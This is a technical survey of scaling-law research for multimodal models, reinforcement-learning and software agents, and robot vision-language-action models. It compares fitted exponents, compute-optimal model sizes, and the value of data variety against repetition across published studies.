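All the laws so far account for how much of each kind of data a model trains on, but not for whether pictures come with their own captions or separately from text. In *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws*, Ma and Narayanan (2026) kept the amount of each kind fixed and varied how much of it came in matched pairs.

In the simplest experiment, a network was given images of four handwritten digits and recordings of four spoken ones. One of its tasks was to give the last digit of the sum of a written digit and a spoken digit, which requires both. Unpaired images and recordings helped with the other tasks, but only matched pairs helped with the sum. The loss on the sum began to fall only after the network had trained on roughly 2,900 different pairs, shown about 40,000 times in total, whereas under a power law it would fall from the start. In a second experiment, where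 a model judged statements about two photographs, the typical threshold was about 2,550 pairs.

Ma and Narayanan replaced the single data term with four terms, for information present in both sources, only in the first, only in the second, and only when the two are combined. They fitted several versions of this formula to runs with less than half the data paired, then used them to predict runs with all of it paired. The best version had an average error of 3.2%, compared with 10.4% for the best of the older formulas, which they had extended to include pairing.

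Ma and Narayanan also suggest why earlier mixture formulas fail to generalise. They cite Mayee Chen and colleagues (2025), who found that no existing method for choosing a mixture consistently beat sampling equally from every source, and who blamed formulas without adequate interaction terms. Ma and Narayanan add that almost all the published formulas they examined have the wrong kind of interaction. In those formulas, extra pictures never make extra text more valuable, but a picture may be useless for some tasks without its caption.

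I expect pairing to matter for large models too, but these experiments give little evidence about the effect of size. Each used a single network to choose among labelled answers, and the largest network had 210 million parameters. Pairing can't explain Aghajanyan's result for speech and text, because that team's recordings and documents did not match each other. The gain there presumably came from something speech and text have in common, such as the structure of language.

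### How often scarce data can be repeated

A generalist model's training data will usually contain far more text than anything else. For language models trained on a single source, the usual rule is that up to about four passes over the data are nearly as good as fresh data. In *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026) at Apple tested what happens when only one part of a mixture repeats. They trained more than 2,000 language models with 101 million to 805 million parameters. In a typical run, they mixed 50 million tokens of German with as much English as the model could use.

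The best number of passes over the scarce data rose with the length of training and reached 15 to 20. With two scarce domains in the mixture, it reached about 30 for the smallest collections. Sedova and colleagues think the constant supply of fresh English stops the model from simply memorising the German. Gato's training repeated its Atari data about 40 times, which is more than the best number in any of these experiments, but none of them used control data.

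Khandelwal and colleagues, by contrast, concluded that repeating images or audio more than twice is rarely worth the compute. In their fit, the second pass over the same images is worth 63% of a pass over new images, the third 23% and the fifth 3%. For audio, the third pass is worth 43% and the fifth 14%.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. Khandelwal's team compared repeated data with fresh data, while Sedova's team asked how often to repeat data when no fresh data is left. In Khandelwal's worked example, a model with 120 billion total parameters trains on 15 trillion tokens. The best mixture under the law repeats a trillion image tokens 2.6 times and half a trillion audio tokens 5.3 times, even though this leaves over 5 trillion available text tokens unused. Some real difference probably remains, because Khandelwal's models were mixtures of experts, which seem to overfit repeated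 data more readily than dense models.

Model size complicates matters. In Sedova's runs, larger models overfitted the scarce data sooner, so they needed fewer repetitions. For the 50 million German tokens, the best share of German in the mixture was 9.5% for the 101-million-parameter model and 1.9% for one with 539 million. The larger models still reached a lower loss on German before overfitting set in. Sedova and colleagues captured both facts with the law

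$$L = E + \frac{K}{N^{\beta}} + \frac{B\,N^{\delta}}{D_{eff}^{\alpha}} + \gamma h$$

where $h$ is the share of scarce data and $D_{eff}$ counts fresh tokens in full but repeated ones at a declining value. The factor $N^{\delta}$ makes a shortage of data hurt more in a larger model. Taken literally, it means that for a fixed amount of data there is a size beyond which more parameters make the model worse. The experiments didn't reach that size.

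This law is useful but imprecise. When the team used a version for a fixed model size to choose the mixture, the median run wasted 26% of its training tokens compared with the best possible mixture, while a formula that treated repeated tokens as fresh wasted 88%. Adding more varied data also works better than repeating a smaller set, even if the added data is of lower quality. In a test with web text graded by quality, the model did much better after 30 billion tokens when its scarce data came from roughly the top tenth of documents than when it repeated the top hundredth.

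### Does a mixture call for a larger model?

Shukor and colleagues directly measured the compute-optimal size for models that learn text and images together from the start. They trained 457 models with 0.3 to 4 billion active parameters. Their main design feeds image patches into the same transformer as the text, much as Gato does, and the models predict only text. The best size grew with compute as $C^{0.53}$, close to the square root that holds for text alone. For an 8-billion-parameter model not used in the fit, the predicted loss was off by about 0.6% on average.

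The exponent ranged from 0.52 to 0.58 across four data mixtures and was higher when text made up more of the data. This variation may be noise, because the exponent had a standard deviation of 0.09 when the team resampled their runs and refitted the law.

| Model and data | Growth of the best size with compute |
|---|---|
| Shukor and colleagues, dense, text and images | $C^{0.53}$ |
| Shukor and colleagues, mixture of experts, text and images | $C^{0.36}$ (active parameters) |
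| Khandelwal and colleagues, mixture of experts, text | $C^{0.50}$ (total parameters) |
| Khandelwal and colleagues, mixture of experts, images | $C^{0.50}$ (total parameters) |
| Khandelwal and colleagues, mixture of experts, audio | $C^{0.62}$ (total parameters) |

The mixture-of-experts results disagree. An exponent of 0.36 means that ten times the compute calls for 2.3 times the parameters, while 0.62 means 4.2 times. Counting total instead of active parameters should not explain much of this difference, because the ratio between the two stayed the same in the body of Khandelwal's models. But the parameter counts also include vocabulary layers, which made up 45% of the smallest model and 13% of the largest, and the dispute between Kaplan and Chinchilla showed that such a choice can change an exponent substantially. The image exponent is also uncertain, because Khandelwal and colleagues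 give two values for one of the constants used to calculate it, and the other value leads to 0.47.

Adding a domain can also move the starting point from which the best size grows. The following calculation is only an illustration. It takes the re-fitted Chinchilla constants for text and assumes that a second domain obeys exactly the same law, matters equally and gets half the tokens. Let $s$ be the fraction of the network's parameters that is effectively available to each domain. The loss in either domain is then

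$$L = E + \frac{A}{(sN)^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{(D/2)^{\beta}}$$

Minimizing this for a fixed budget changes the best size by a factor of

$$\left(\frac{s^{-\alpha}}{2^{\beta}}\right)^{\frac{1}{\alpha+\beta}}$$

compared with text alone. The table gives the best parameter count for a budget of $10^{22}$ FLOP and for twice that.

| Case | $10^{22}$ FLOP | $2\times10^{22}$ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Text alone | 9.1 billion | 12.9 billion |
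| Two domains, no loss of capacity ($s=1$) | 6.4 billion | 9.1 billion |
| Two domains, capacity loss as fitted for text ($s=0.79$) | 7.1 billion | 10.1 billion |
| Two domains, capacity split in half ($s=0.5$) | 8.9 billion | 12.7 billion |
| Two domains, capacity loss as fitted for audio ($s=0.39$) | 10.0 billion | 14.3 billion |

With a fixed compute budget, adding a second domain usually makes the best model smaller. Each domain gets only half the tokens, so the developer should train on more tokens in total, which the budget allows only if the model is smaller. The best size rises only if sharing leaves each domain with less than about half the network. Interference that makes tokens less useful also lowers the best size, as having fewer tokens does. Adding the fitted interference between text and images to the $s=0.79$ case lowers the best size from 7.1 to 6.2 billion parameters.

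If adding the second domain also doubles the compute budget, the best size is between 9.1 billion parameters, the original size, and 14.3 billion. So a generalist needs more parameters than a specialist if its domains compete strongly for capacity or if it is trained with much more compute, not merely because it does more things.

It is still unclear whether any of these laws hold at the size of current models. Bu and colleagues trained joint text-and-image models with 1.5 to 8 billion active parameters, and up to 14 billion in total. After rescaling, the training curves for models of different sizes fell on a common line. This held for the text loss, the image loss and many test scores, so small joint runs may help predict how a larger one will progress. But the team used the same mixture and 100 tokens per active parameter in every run, so the results don't show which model size or mixture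 is best.

They also applied the method to MAI-Base-2, a Microsoft text model with 2.8 trillion total and 80 billion active parameters. Using much smaller models and MAI-Base-2's first few checkpoints, they predicted its final loss to within 0.3%. No joint law has passed a test at that scale. Aghajanyan's 30-billion-parameter model was about a hundredth the size of MAI-Base-2. By the $6ND$ rule, Bu and colleagues' largest joint model took about $4\times10^{22}$ FLOP to train, and MAI-Base-2 took about 600 times as much.

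Even ordinary scaling laws can be ambiguous over a gap that wide, and the joint laws have more constants to estimate; Khandelwal's has 26. The evidence supports extending roughly square-root growth to dense models of text and images at a few billion parameters, but it is too limited to give a parameter count for a frontier generalist. None of these mixtures included the actions of an agent.

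## Scaling laws for agents in games, simulations and software

Scaling laws are harder to fit for agents than for text because an agent's reward need not improve smoothly with more training the way a language model's loss does. In StarPilot, a simple space shooter, the agent gets 1 point for each enemy it destroys and 10 for reaching the end of the level. Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, point out that an agent needs some skill at aiming and dodging to average 5 or 10 points, but little more skill to average 15 or 20. The shape of the reward curve depends on how the game's designers award points.

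In reinforcement learning, an agent's actions affect what it sees next, so its training data changes as it improves, whereas a language model trains on documents that stay the same whatever it predicts. Games also differ in difficulty, and there is no common unit for measuring it, so a law fitted to one game may be useless for another.

### Making the game bigger

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, got around the last problem by using Hex, a game in which two players race to connect opposite sides of a board of adjustable size. Jones trained about 200 networks, ranging from a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons, on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. They learned with AlphaZero, a DeepMind method in which a network plays against itself and searches ahead through possible moves. Jones rated them by Elo, the chess system in which the gap between two ratings gives the odds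 of winning.

Between random and perfect play, each tenfold increase in training compute added about 500 Elo points, so a player with twice its opponent's compute won about two games in three. Each extra row and column multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven, so a 9×9 board took roughly 120,000 times as much as a 3×3 board. Curves fitted to results on small boards predicted results on large ones well, and the error shrank quickly as Jones added more boards to the fit.

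Jones also found that ten times more training compute could replace about 15 times as much searching during play. This could help an agent with a deadline, since it would need less computation when it acts.

Hex is unusually convenient to study because a single number describes its difficulty and a program that plays perfectly on these boards already existed. Most tasks a generalist agent might face have neither a single measure of difficulty nor a perfect player.

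### Replacing the reward

Hilton's team, at OpenAI, replaced reward with a measure they call intrinsic performance. An agent's intrinsic performance, $I$, is the least compute with which any model in the same family reaches the same reward. With $N$ parameters and $E$ interactions with the game, they found

$$\frac{1}{I^{\beta}} = \frac{a}{N^{\alpha_N}} + \frac{b}{E^{\alpha_E}}$$

where the other symbols are fitted constants. This has the same structure as the text laws, with interactions in place of tokens, and the best model size again grows as a power of compute, with exponent $\alpha_E/(\alpha_N+\alpha_E)$.

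The exponent was between about 0.40 and 0.65 for three simple video games, including StarPilot, and about 0.76 for a one-on-one version of the strategy game Dota 2. Hilton and colleagues were cautious about these values because they took measurements partway through long runs instead of training separately for each budget. They thought that careful measurement might give about 0.5 everywhere. Researchers also can't use intrinsic performance to forecast a score that no model has reached, because it is defined by the compute used to reach that score.

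Their finding about the starting point of the curve is more secure. For a given amount of compute, the best model for a game was smaller than the best model for text or images, sometimes hundreds of times smaller. They suspected that the delay between an action and its reward caused this. To test the idea, they trained a network to label handwritten digits. Each guess earned an immediate reward, but the training procedure also spread credit for that reward over earlier guesses, and they increased the number of guesses that shared it. The number of examples needed rose roughly linearly with that number, while the exponent changed much less. Long tasks therefore need more experience at each model size, which leaves less compute for parameters.

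Environments that take a lot of compute to run, however, favor larger models. If one simulator step takes as much compute as running a network of a certain size, using a much smaller network reduces total compute only slightly and makes poor use of the experience the simulator generates. This could matter for software agents, whose environments may have to run a long set of tests before giving a reward.

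*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (Zheng, Lyle and colleagues, October 2026) corrected several of these weaknesses. The Google DeepMind team trained separately for each compute budget, after tuning the batch size and learning rate. They used two games, StarPilot and Craftax, a survival game with dungeons. To measure performance in Elo, they turned each single-player game into a contest in which two agents play the same levels and the higher score wins. Ten times the compute raised an agent's Elo enough to win on about four levels in five.

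The best model size, measured as compute per frame of the game, grew as $C^{0.44}$ in StarPilot and $C^{0.43}$ in Craftax. At ten times the largest budget used in the fit, the predicted best size was 31% too high for StarPilot and 3% too high for Craftax. Elo forecasts stayed far more accurate than raw-score forecasts, but they were too high when extrapolated further. Between $10^{18}$ and $10^{19}$ FLOP, the Craftax agents gained only about half the predicted Elo.

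Craftax also shows how changes in an agent's data can disrupt a scaling law. The larger of two models performed better at $10^{14}$ FLOP, the smaller at $3\times10^{14}$, and the larger again at $10^{15}$. Over this range, the agents learned to enter the dungeon and stopped fighting the enemies outside, although fighting still earned points. Zheng and colleagues think the agents could reuse the capacity previously needed for fighting, so extra parameters helped little, while the smaller model saw more frames for the same compute. They doubt that one scaling law can cover every environment.

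### Learning from recordings

Imitation avoids much of this trouble because the recordings don't change and the loss is the ordinary prediction loss. Pearce and colleagues used 8.6 years of recorded human play from *Bleeding Edge* to train both the imitation models described earlier and world models, which predict the next image of the game from earlier images and actions. An agent can plan by using a world model to predict the results of its actions.

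They estimated the exponent for the best size in two ways, by picking out the best models at each budget and by fitting the Chinchilla formula:

| What the model learns | From the best models | From the formula |
|---|---|---|
| World model, 256 tokens per image | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| World model, 540 tokens per image | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Imitation, 540 tokens per image | not possible | 0.32 |
| Imitation, one vector per image | 0.66 | 0.47 |

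The team prefers the first method where it is available. The choice matters most for imitation with one vector per image, where it changes whether the results favour growing the model or the data faster.

Dividing each image into more tokens raised the exponent for world models. The same happened with five different tokenizers on recordings of a robot arm, and with text. A language model trained on single characters had an exponent of 0.66, compared with 0.44 for one trained on word pieces. The usual value of one half for text therefore depends partly on how the text is divided.

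The world model and the imitation model with 540 tokens per image had the same architecture and data but different tasks, and their exponents were very different. The world model learns from about 97% of the tokens it processes, and the imitation model from about 3%. Actions are also a vaguer target than images, since a player may run straight ahead to chase an enemy or to escape one. To check whether these differences explain the gap, Pearce's team trained tiny models on Shakespeare. When they counted only the last of every 16 characters and merged all possible answers into two classes, the exponent fell from 0.63 to 0.15.

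A transformer that encodes each image as 540 tokens processes 556 tokens per action, including the action's own tokens, while one that encodes each image as a single vector processes one input. With the same number of parameters, the first does about 556 times as much computation per action. A small network that uses 540 tokens per image can keep improving for a very long time, which makes the best model size smaller.

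The exponent of 0.32 looks especially unreliable. Pearce's team put the best size for an imitation model at 2 million parameters for $10^{18}$ FLOP and 11 million for $10^{19}$. That is a 5.5-fold increase, whereas an exponent of 0.32 gives a 2.1-fold increase.

The team tested the world-model law at a larger scale by training a model with 894 million parameters on ten times the compute of the earlier runs. Its size and data matched the law's prediction well at about $1.6\times10^{21}$ FLOP. However, the team chose the point on the training curve where the loss came closest to the forecast, which makes this a weaker test. At that point, the model had processed about 330 tokens per parameter by the $6ND$ rule, compared with 20 in the Chinchilla rule for text.

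Even with the right exponent, a developer would still need the right starting point. For the same $10^{19}$ FLOP, the best sizes are far apart:

| What the network learns | Best size for $10^{19}$ FLOP |
|---|---|
| Text, by the Chinchilla rule | 290 million parameters |
| World model of *Bleeding Edge*, 540 tokens per image | 110 million |
| Imitation in *Bleeding Edge*, 540 tokens per image | 11 million |
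| Craftax by reinforcement learning | roughly 12 million |

The Craftax figure is converted from the compute that Zheng's agent used per frame, assuming a dense network. No single rule for model size can cover these cases, and a generalist agent would combine several of them in one network.

### New environments, new tasks or more attempts

In all these laws, experience is a single quantity, such as frames or tokens. But a developer training an agent to use software can add experience in several ways, some more useful than others.

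In the position paper *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (May 2026), Zhang, Kong and colleagues distinguish three ways to scale an agent's training. Trajectory scaling collects more attempts at the same tasks. Task scaling adds new goals or starting conditions under the same rules. Environment scaling changes the rules themselves, meaning what actions are available, how the world responds, what the agent can observe or how it gets feedback. They argue that more attempts and more tasks mainly build skill within one set of rules, so an agent that must cope with unfamiliar rules has to train on many different ones. They concede that an agent with a stable job in one domain may gain most from more tasks, and that skills learned in synthetic environments may not transfer to real ones.

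He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, measured the effects of environments, tasks and attempts per task separately. They took pretrained language models, mostly with 4 to 14 billion parameters, and trained them by reinforcement learning to solve mathematics problems with code, repair software, browse websites and operate apps. They used $L = -\log p$ in place of a loss, where $p$ is the success rate on held-out tasks. For an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics and code, the fitted exponents were 0.41 for environments, 0.26 for tasks and 0.11 for attempts per task. The exponents ranked in the same order in all 21 combinations of model, training method and domain. This agrees with robot studies, where diversity often helps more than repeating the same conditions, according to *Teach and Grow* (2026).

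The sizes of these exponents conflict with other numbers in the same paper. In a preliminary sweep with the same model and domain, going from 64 to 256 environments raised success from 28.1% to 31.2%, whereas the reported slopes would have taken it to about 47%. Going from two to eight attempts per task in that sweep raised success more, by 5.2 points. The starting points differ, so this doesn't refute the order of the exponents, but it makes them hard to rely on.

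A more convincing experiment does not rely on a fitted scaling law. He and colleagues kept the number of environments at 64 and the compute fixed, but varied how many separate worlds (distinct code repositories, apps or websites) the environments came from. The model solved 18.0% of software problems in repositories it had never seen when the environments were 64 variants of one repository, and 26.1% when they were eight variants of each of eight repositories. Using more apps or websites gave similar gains.

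This supports the call for variety but not quite the position paper's reason for it, because unfamiliar content helped most, whether or not the rules were also unfamiliar. The exponent was 0.28 for changing the tools, feedback format or other rules within a world, about the same as for adding tasks. It was 0.44 for adding worlds, and 0.46 when only the repository changed and the test set-up stayed fixed. A new repository under the same rules is arguably closer to Zhang's task scaling than to environment scaling.

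A synthetic environment cost about $4.10 to generate and a task $0.18, so buying more tasks was better value than buying another variant of an existing world. He et al. estimate that new worlds give the best return only if they cost no more than about $40 each, and that a real repository with working tests may well cost more.

Apple's study, Szot, Abnar and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis*, appeared in October 2026. The team had a language model write 64 artificial apps, such as shops and music players, containing over 10,000 functions that an agent could call. They then trained 849 models, starting from language models with 2, 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters. These learned by copying a stronger model's successful attempts, because running reinforcement learning for every setting would have cost too much. The fitted law is

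$$P = \sigma\big(c_0 + c_A \log_2 (A\,S\,D)\big)\;\sigma\big(b_0 + b_T \log_2 T\big)^{\nu}$$

$P$ is the model's performance, scaled so that 0 is its score before training and 1 is the best score of any trained model. $\sigma$ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1. $A$ is the number of apps, $S$ the number of starting databases per task, $D$ the amount of data in each database and $T$ the number of tasks per app. The first factor sets a ceiling that more tasks per app can't raise, and the second determines how close the model gets to it.

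The team fitted this law without the quarter of runs that used the most compute, some of which used 16 times as much as any run in the fit. The law's average error on these excluded runs was 0.03, compared with 0.17 for a law that used only the number of tasks. This is good evidence that composition matters, at least for data from this one generator.

More variety did not always help. With 64 to 512 tasks, eight apps worked best, and 64 apps were clearly better only from about 4,000 tasks. Szot and colleagues suggest that practice with fewer tools and data structures brings larger gains at first. The ceiling also depends on the product of $A$, $S$ and $D$, so doubling the starting databases has the same effect on it as doubling the apps. Under Zhang and colleagues' definitions, a new app is a new environment but a new starting database is only a new task. The Apple law is therefore evidence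 for variety in general, not for new rules in particular.

### Parameters compared with variety

Neither study shows that variety can replace parameters. He and colleagues also compared models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and found an exponent of 0.30 for size, between those for environments and tasks. The exponents alone don't determine which increase helps more, because each term in the law also has its own constant. With their constants, an 8-billion-parameter model trained in 256 environments would gain almost exactly as much from doubling its parameters as from doubling its environments.

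They also conclude that the best model size grows only as $C^{0.26}$, which would strongly favour experience over parameters. This doesn't follow from their equations. They assume that the total cost is the sum of the costs of parameters, environments, tasks and attempts, and their solution then has the best size growing roughly in proportion to the budget. The budget also leaves out the cost of pretraining the language model, which rises with its size.

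Apple's law has no term for parameters, since the team fitted it separately at each size. Their success rates on AppWorld, a test in which agents operate apps they did not train on, allow a direct comparison:

| Training data | 4 billion | 9 billion | 27 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7% | 26.4% | 61.5% |
| 32,768 tasks, less variety | 38.4% | 53.0% | 73.8% |
| 32,768 tasks, more variety | 45.0% | 56.2% | 74.1% |
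| All tasks, four passes | 66.4% | 77.0% | 81.5% |

Making the same number of tasks more varied added 6.6 points to the smallest model's score and 0.3 to the largest model's. The largest model gained 2 to 4 points on the other tests, so variety still helped at 27 billion parameters. Moving from 4 to 27 billion parameters on the more varied data added 29 points. The larger models were also better at language and code before agent training, so not all of that gain comes from their size during that training. When trained on all the data, the 4-billion-parameter model beat the 27-billion-parameter model that had no agent training, but not the one trained on the 32,768 more varied tasks.

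For an agent like Gato, this suggests that a larger network would probably have helped, but that its experience was less varied than the total of 604 tasks implies, since 254 came from DeepMind Lab alone. With a larger budget, DeepMind would probably have done better to add new environments as well as parameters.

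## Scaling laws for robot models trained on robot data

Robot models learn mostly by imitating recordings, as Gato did, because an hour of robot practice takes a machine, real objects and usually a person. A software agent, by contrast, can practise in many copies of an app at once. Most collections of recordings large enough to test how robot models scale date from 2025 and 2026, and the results conflict on whether parameters or data matter more.

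### What a robot model learns to predict

The most common design is the vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot actions. It combines a large network already trained on images and text, called the backbone, with a smaller network that produces the actions. In the middle-sized version of *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026), the backbone holds 4.4 billion of the 5.1 billion parameters. So a larger robot model is mostly one with a larger backbone, which also tends to have learned more about the world before any training on robot data.

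Given the camera images $o_t$ and the instruction $\ell$, training adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to maximize

$$\log \pi_\theta(a_{t:t+H} \mid o_t, \ell)$$

This is the log-probability of the action chunk that the demonstrator performed next. An action chunk is a short sequence of robot commands, often a few dozen. Unlike Gato, which predicted a bin number for each command, Xiaomi's model outputs exact values, using a method called flow matching. Training blends the recorded actions $a$ with random noise $\epsilon$,

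$$a^{\tau} = \tau a + (1-\tau)\epsilon$$

and the network learns to output $a - \epsilon$, the direction from the noise to the recorded actions. To act, the model starts from pure noise and takes five steps, each time moving a fifth of the predicted distance.

Researchers usually measure progress by validation error, the average squared difference between predicted and recorded actions in demonstrations kept out of training. This error depends on the robot and the units, so results from different laboratories are rarely comparable.

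### Why robot data is scarce

The most relevant recordings come from teleoperation, in which a person steers a real robot through a task. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, describes an effort in which 50 people at 13 institutions took a year to collect 76,000 demonstrations. It also cites Goldberg's estimate that the largest teleoperation datasets in 2025 amounted to about a year of robot experience. By comparison, a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a vision-language model.

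Companies have responded by recording people instead of robots. A handheld gripper with a camera costs a few hundred dollars, and three people using one design collected 1,400 demonstrations in 12 person-hours. The gripper's fingers match the robot's, but the recording doesn't show how the robot's arm should move or, without extra sensors, how much force to apply. Video from a head-mounted camera is even cheaper but contains no robot commands.

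Much of the "robot data" in recent scaling studies is of these kinds. Xiaomi collected its 100,000 hours of pretraining data with handheld grippers, then adapted the model to robot bodies and ordinary instructions with about 10,000 further hours, most of them from real robots.

### GEN-0's size threshold

The best-known evidence that robot models need a minimum size comes from *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, a blog post that the robotics company Generalist published in November 2025. Generalist had 270,000 hours of manipulation data, about 31 years' worth, and was adding 10,000 hours a week. At that rate, matching the 100,000 years of material used to train a vision-language model would take about 1,700 years.

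Generalist trained models with 1, 6 and 7 billion parameters and measured their prediction error on a long task that it had kept out of training. The 1-billion-parameter model soon stopped improving, while the two larger ones kept improving. Generalist calls this stall "ossification" and notes that researchers had seen it in language models only at around 10 million parameters. The company suggests that physical skill may need a larger minimum model size than abstract reasoning.

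Three model sizes, two of them almost the same, are too few to support that comparison. The threshold, if there is one, could lie anywhere between 1 and 6 billion parameters. Generalist measured the effect of size only through prediction error.

Its evidence on data is broader. It fine-tuned models that had trained on different amounts of pretraining data, using 16 sets of tasks, and fitted the error on each set with

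$$L(D) = \left(\frac{D_c}{D}\right)^{\alpha_D}$$

where $D$ is the number of recorded action sequences in pretraining and $D_c$ and $\alpha_D$ are fitted constants. Each doubling of the data multiplies the error by $2^{-\alpha_D}$. Unlike the Chinchilla formula, this law has no floor, so it implies that enough data would remove all error. That can't be right for human demonstrations, because two people may do the same task in different ways. The law is more useful for estimating the value of the next few doublings than for predicting where progress will end.

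More pretraining data also raised success rates on real robots, in tests where the evaluators did not know which model they were watching. This held even when Generalist fine-tuned the models on only 5.6 hours of data for the task.

In April 2026, Generalist announced GEN-1, which trained on over 500,000 hours. The pretraining data came entirely from people wearing recording devices, and each reported result needed only about one hour of robot data. Average success was 99%, compared with 64% for GEN-0 and 19% for a model without pretraining. Those averages match the three tasks for which the company gives separate results:

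| Task | No pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuums | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |

GEN-1 shows that a robot can become very reliable at simple tasks with little data from that robot. It is weak evidence about the best model size, because Generalist did not give its parameter count and changed much else at the same time, adding reinforcement learning, human guidance and new methods for running the model. According to the August 2026 Chinese news article *Gen1.5 模型带来重要进展* from 华尔街见闻, GEN-1's successor, GEN-1.5, can attempt a new task after one demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds, with no change to its parameters.

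### Xiaomi's data bottleneck

*Xiaomi-Robotics-1*, published in July 2026, seems to support the opposite conclusion. Xiaomi trained models with 2.6, 5.1 and 10.5 billion parameters on the same 20,000-hour subset of its full collection. It also trained the 5.1-billion-parameter model on an eighth, a quarter and a half of that subset.

Validation error fell with both model size and data, but it varied less between model sizes than between amounts of data. With an eighth or a quarter of the data, the error fell at first and then rose, a sign of overfitting. Xiaomi concluded that a few billion parameters may already be enough for this dataset and that data was the main bottleneck.

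The team then adapted each model to real robots and tested it on four household tasks, such as putting away shoes and packing a bag. The rooms and objects in these tests were not in the model's training data.

| Change in pretraining | Success on real robots |
|---|---|
| From no action data to 2,500 hours (5.1 billion parameters) | 26% to 53% |
| From 2,500 to 20,000 hours (5.1 billion parameters) | 53% to 75% |
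| From 10,000 to 20,000 hours (5.1 billion parameters) | 69% to 75% |
| From 2.6 to 5.1 billion parameters (20,000 hours) | 61% to 75% |
| From 5.1 to 10.5 billion parameters (20,000 hours) | 75% to 79% |

Model size looks more important in these results than in the prediction errors. Increasing the data from 2,500 to 20,000 hours (three doublings) added about 7 points per doubling, and increasing the model from 2.6 to 10.5 billion parameters (two doublings) added about 9. The first few thousand hours of action data clearly mattered most, but after that, doubling the model's size helped about as much as doubling the data.

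The small differences are uncertain. If a robot's true success rate is 75%, its measured rate over 50 trials has a standard error of about 6 percentage points. The gain from 5.1 to 10.5 billion parameters could easily be noise, and the larger model did slightly worse on one of the four tasks.

### More hours and more bodies

Adding recordings of real robots to the training data brings similar gains. *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) introduced LingBot-VLA, a model trained on about 20,000 hours of teleoperation from nine types of two-armed robot. The researchers increased the pretraining data from 3,000 to 20,000 hours and tested the results on 25 tasks. Success was still rising at 20,000 hours, and the trend was broadly similar on each of the three robot types tested.

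But on a full set of 100 tasks, the best version of LingBot-VLA succeeded in only 17% of trials, even after fine-tuning on 130 demonstrations per task for each robot. The strongest competing model reached 13%. Performance can therefore improve with more data and still be low, and GEN-1's 99% on three tasks is weak evidence of how a robot would do on a hundred. Since the scaling test varied only the data, it can't show whether a larger model would have done better.

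The choice of robots in the data also matters. One competitor, NVIDIA's GR00T N1.6, succeeded 14% of the time on a robot that featured heavily in its pretraining data and 3% to 6% of the time on the other three. Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to the first robot's heavy presence in that data.

Ai, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion*, tested whether a model could learn to control robots it had never encountered. They generated about 1,000 simulated bodies with two, four or six legs and used reinforcement learning to train a separate expert to walk with each body. They then trained one network to imitate all the experts, much as Gato's developers had done. The more bodies the network trained on, the better it controlled new ones, including real robots. According to *Physical AI*, adding new bodies helped substantially more than adding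 data from the same bodies.

This is good evidence that variety helps with walking, but the result may not carry over to robots that handle objects. Ai's robot bodies all came from one generator, whereas real robots differ in their cameras, grippers and command formats. *Rethinking Visual-Language-Action Model Scaling* (2026) found that simply mixing data from different robots often made performance worse. Expressing each command as a movement of the hand relative to its current position worked best in that study, and Xiaomi used a similar format to combine its gripper and robot data.

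### When does size become the limit?

The GEN-0 and Xiaomi experiments conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Xiaomi's smallest model, at 2.6 billion parameters, was larger than the one that stalled in Generalist's experiments. Generalist also had 13.5 times as much data as Xiaomi used in its size comparison.

The Chinchilla formula shows why the amount of data matters here. Doubling either the parameters or the data removes a fixed fraction of its own error term. When data is scarce, the data term is large, so extra hours of data reduce error more than extra parameters do. As data accumulates, the data term shrinks until the size term is the main source of avoidable error.

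The following example is an inference, not a fit to either company's results. It assumes that both datasets follow the same scaling law, that both exponents are 0.35 (close to the values for text), and that the data term for Xiaomi's 5.1-billion-parameter model is twice as large as the size term. Gains are expressed in units of that model's size term.

| Model and data | Gain from doubling parameters | Gain from doubling data |
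|---|---|---|
| 5.1 billion parameters, 20,000 hours | 0.22 | 0.43 |
| 1 billion parameters, 20,000 hours | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| 1 billion parameters, 270,000 hours | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| 7 billion parameters, 270,000 hours | 0.19 | 0.17 |

The best use of the next doubling changes between the first row and the third. The crossover point depends on the assumed starting ratio, but with these exponents, the size term becomes 4.4 times as important relative to the data term between those rows for any starting ratio.

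But the formula doesn't fully explain GEN-0. It implies that extra data lowers error equally in small and large models, but Generalist's small model stopped improving while the larger ones kept improving. Part of the difference may come from the chart, which plots error against training compute. At equal compute, a 1-billion-parameter model has processed about seven times as many examples as a 7-billion-parameter model, so it should level off first. The corrected law from *Skaling*, in which larger models gain more from extra data, would also fit better. The small model's training settings may also have been poorly chosen, as in the dispute between Kaplan and Chinchilla.

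A smaller experiment supports the idea that size matters little while data is scarce. *EgoStudy* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained vision-language-action models with backbones of 4 and 8 billion parameters on up to about 1,850 hours of first-person human video and a fixed amount of robot data. More video reduced the error in predicting wrist movement by the same amount at both sizes.

They found a different pattern in world-action models, which predict future video as well as actions. A model with a 14-billion-parameter video backbone improved with more human data, while one with a 5-billion-parameter backbone had difficulty improving. The two backbones also came from different generations, so size may not fully explain the difference. But predicting video probably takes more capacity than predicting actions alone. This is consistent with Pearce's team finding larger exponents for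 world models than for imitation with the same image tokens.

The inference has one important exception, because a larger backbone brings more knowledge from its earlier training as well as more capacity. *ScaleVLA* (2026), which used a backbone of 552 billion parameters, found the backbone's features most valuable in difficult conditions, such as when robot data was scarce. The worked example above omits this benefit because it counts only robot data.

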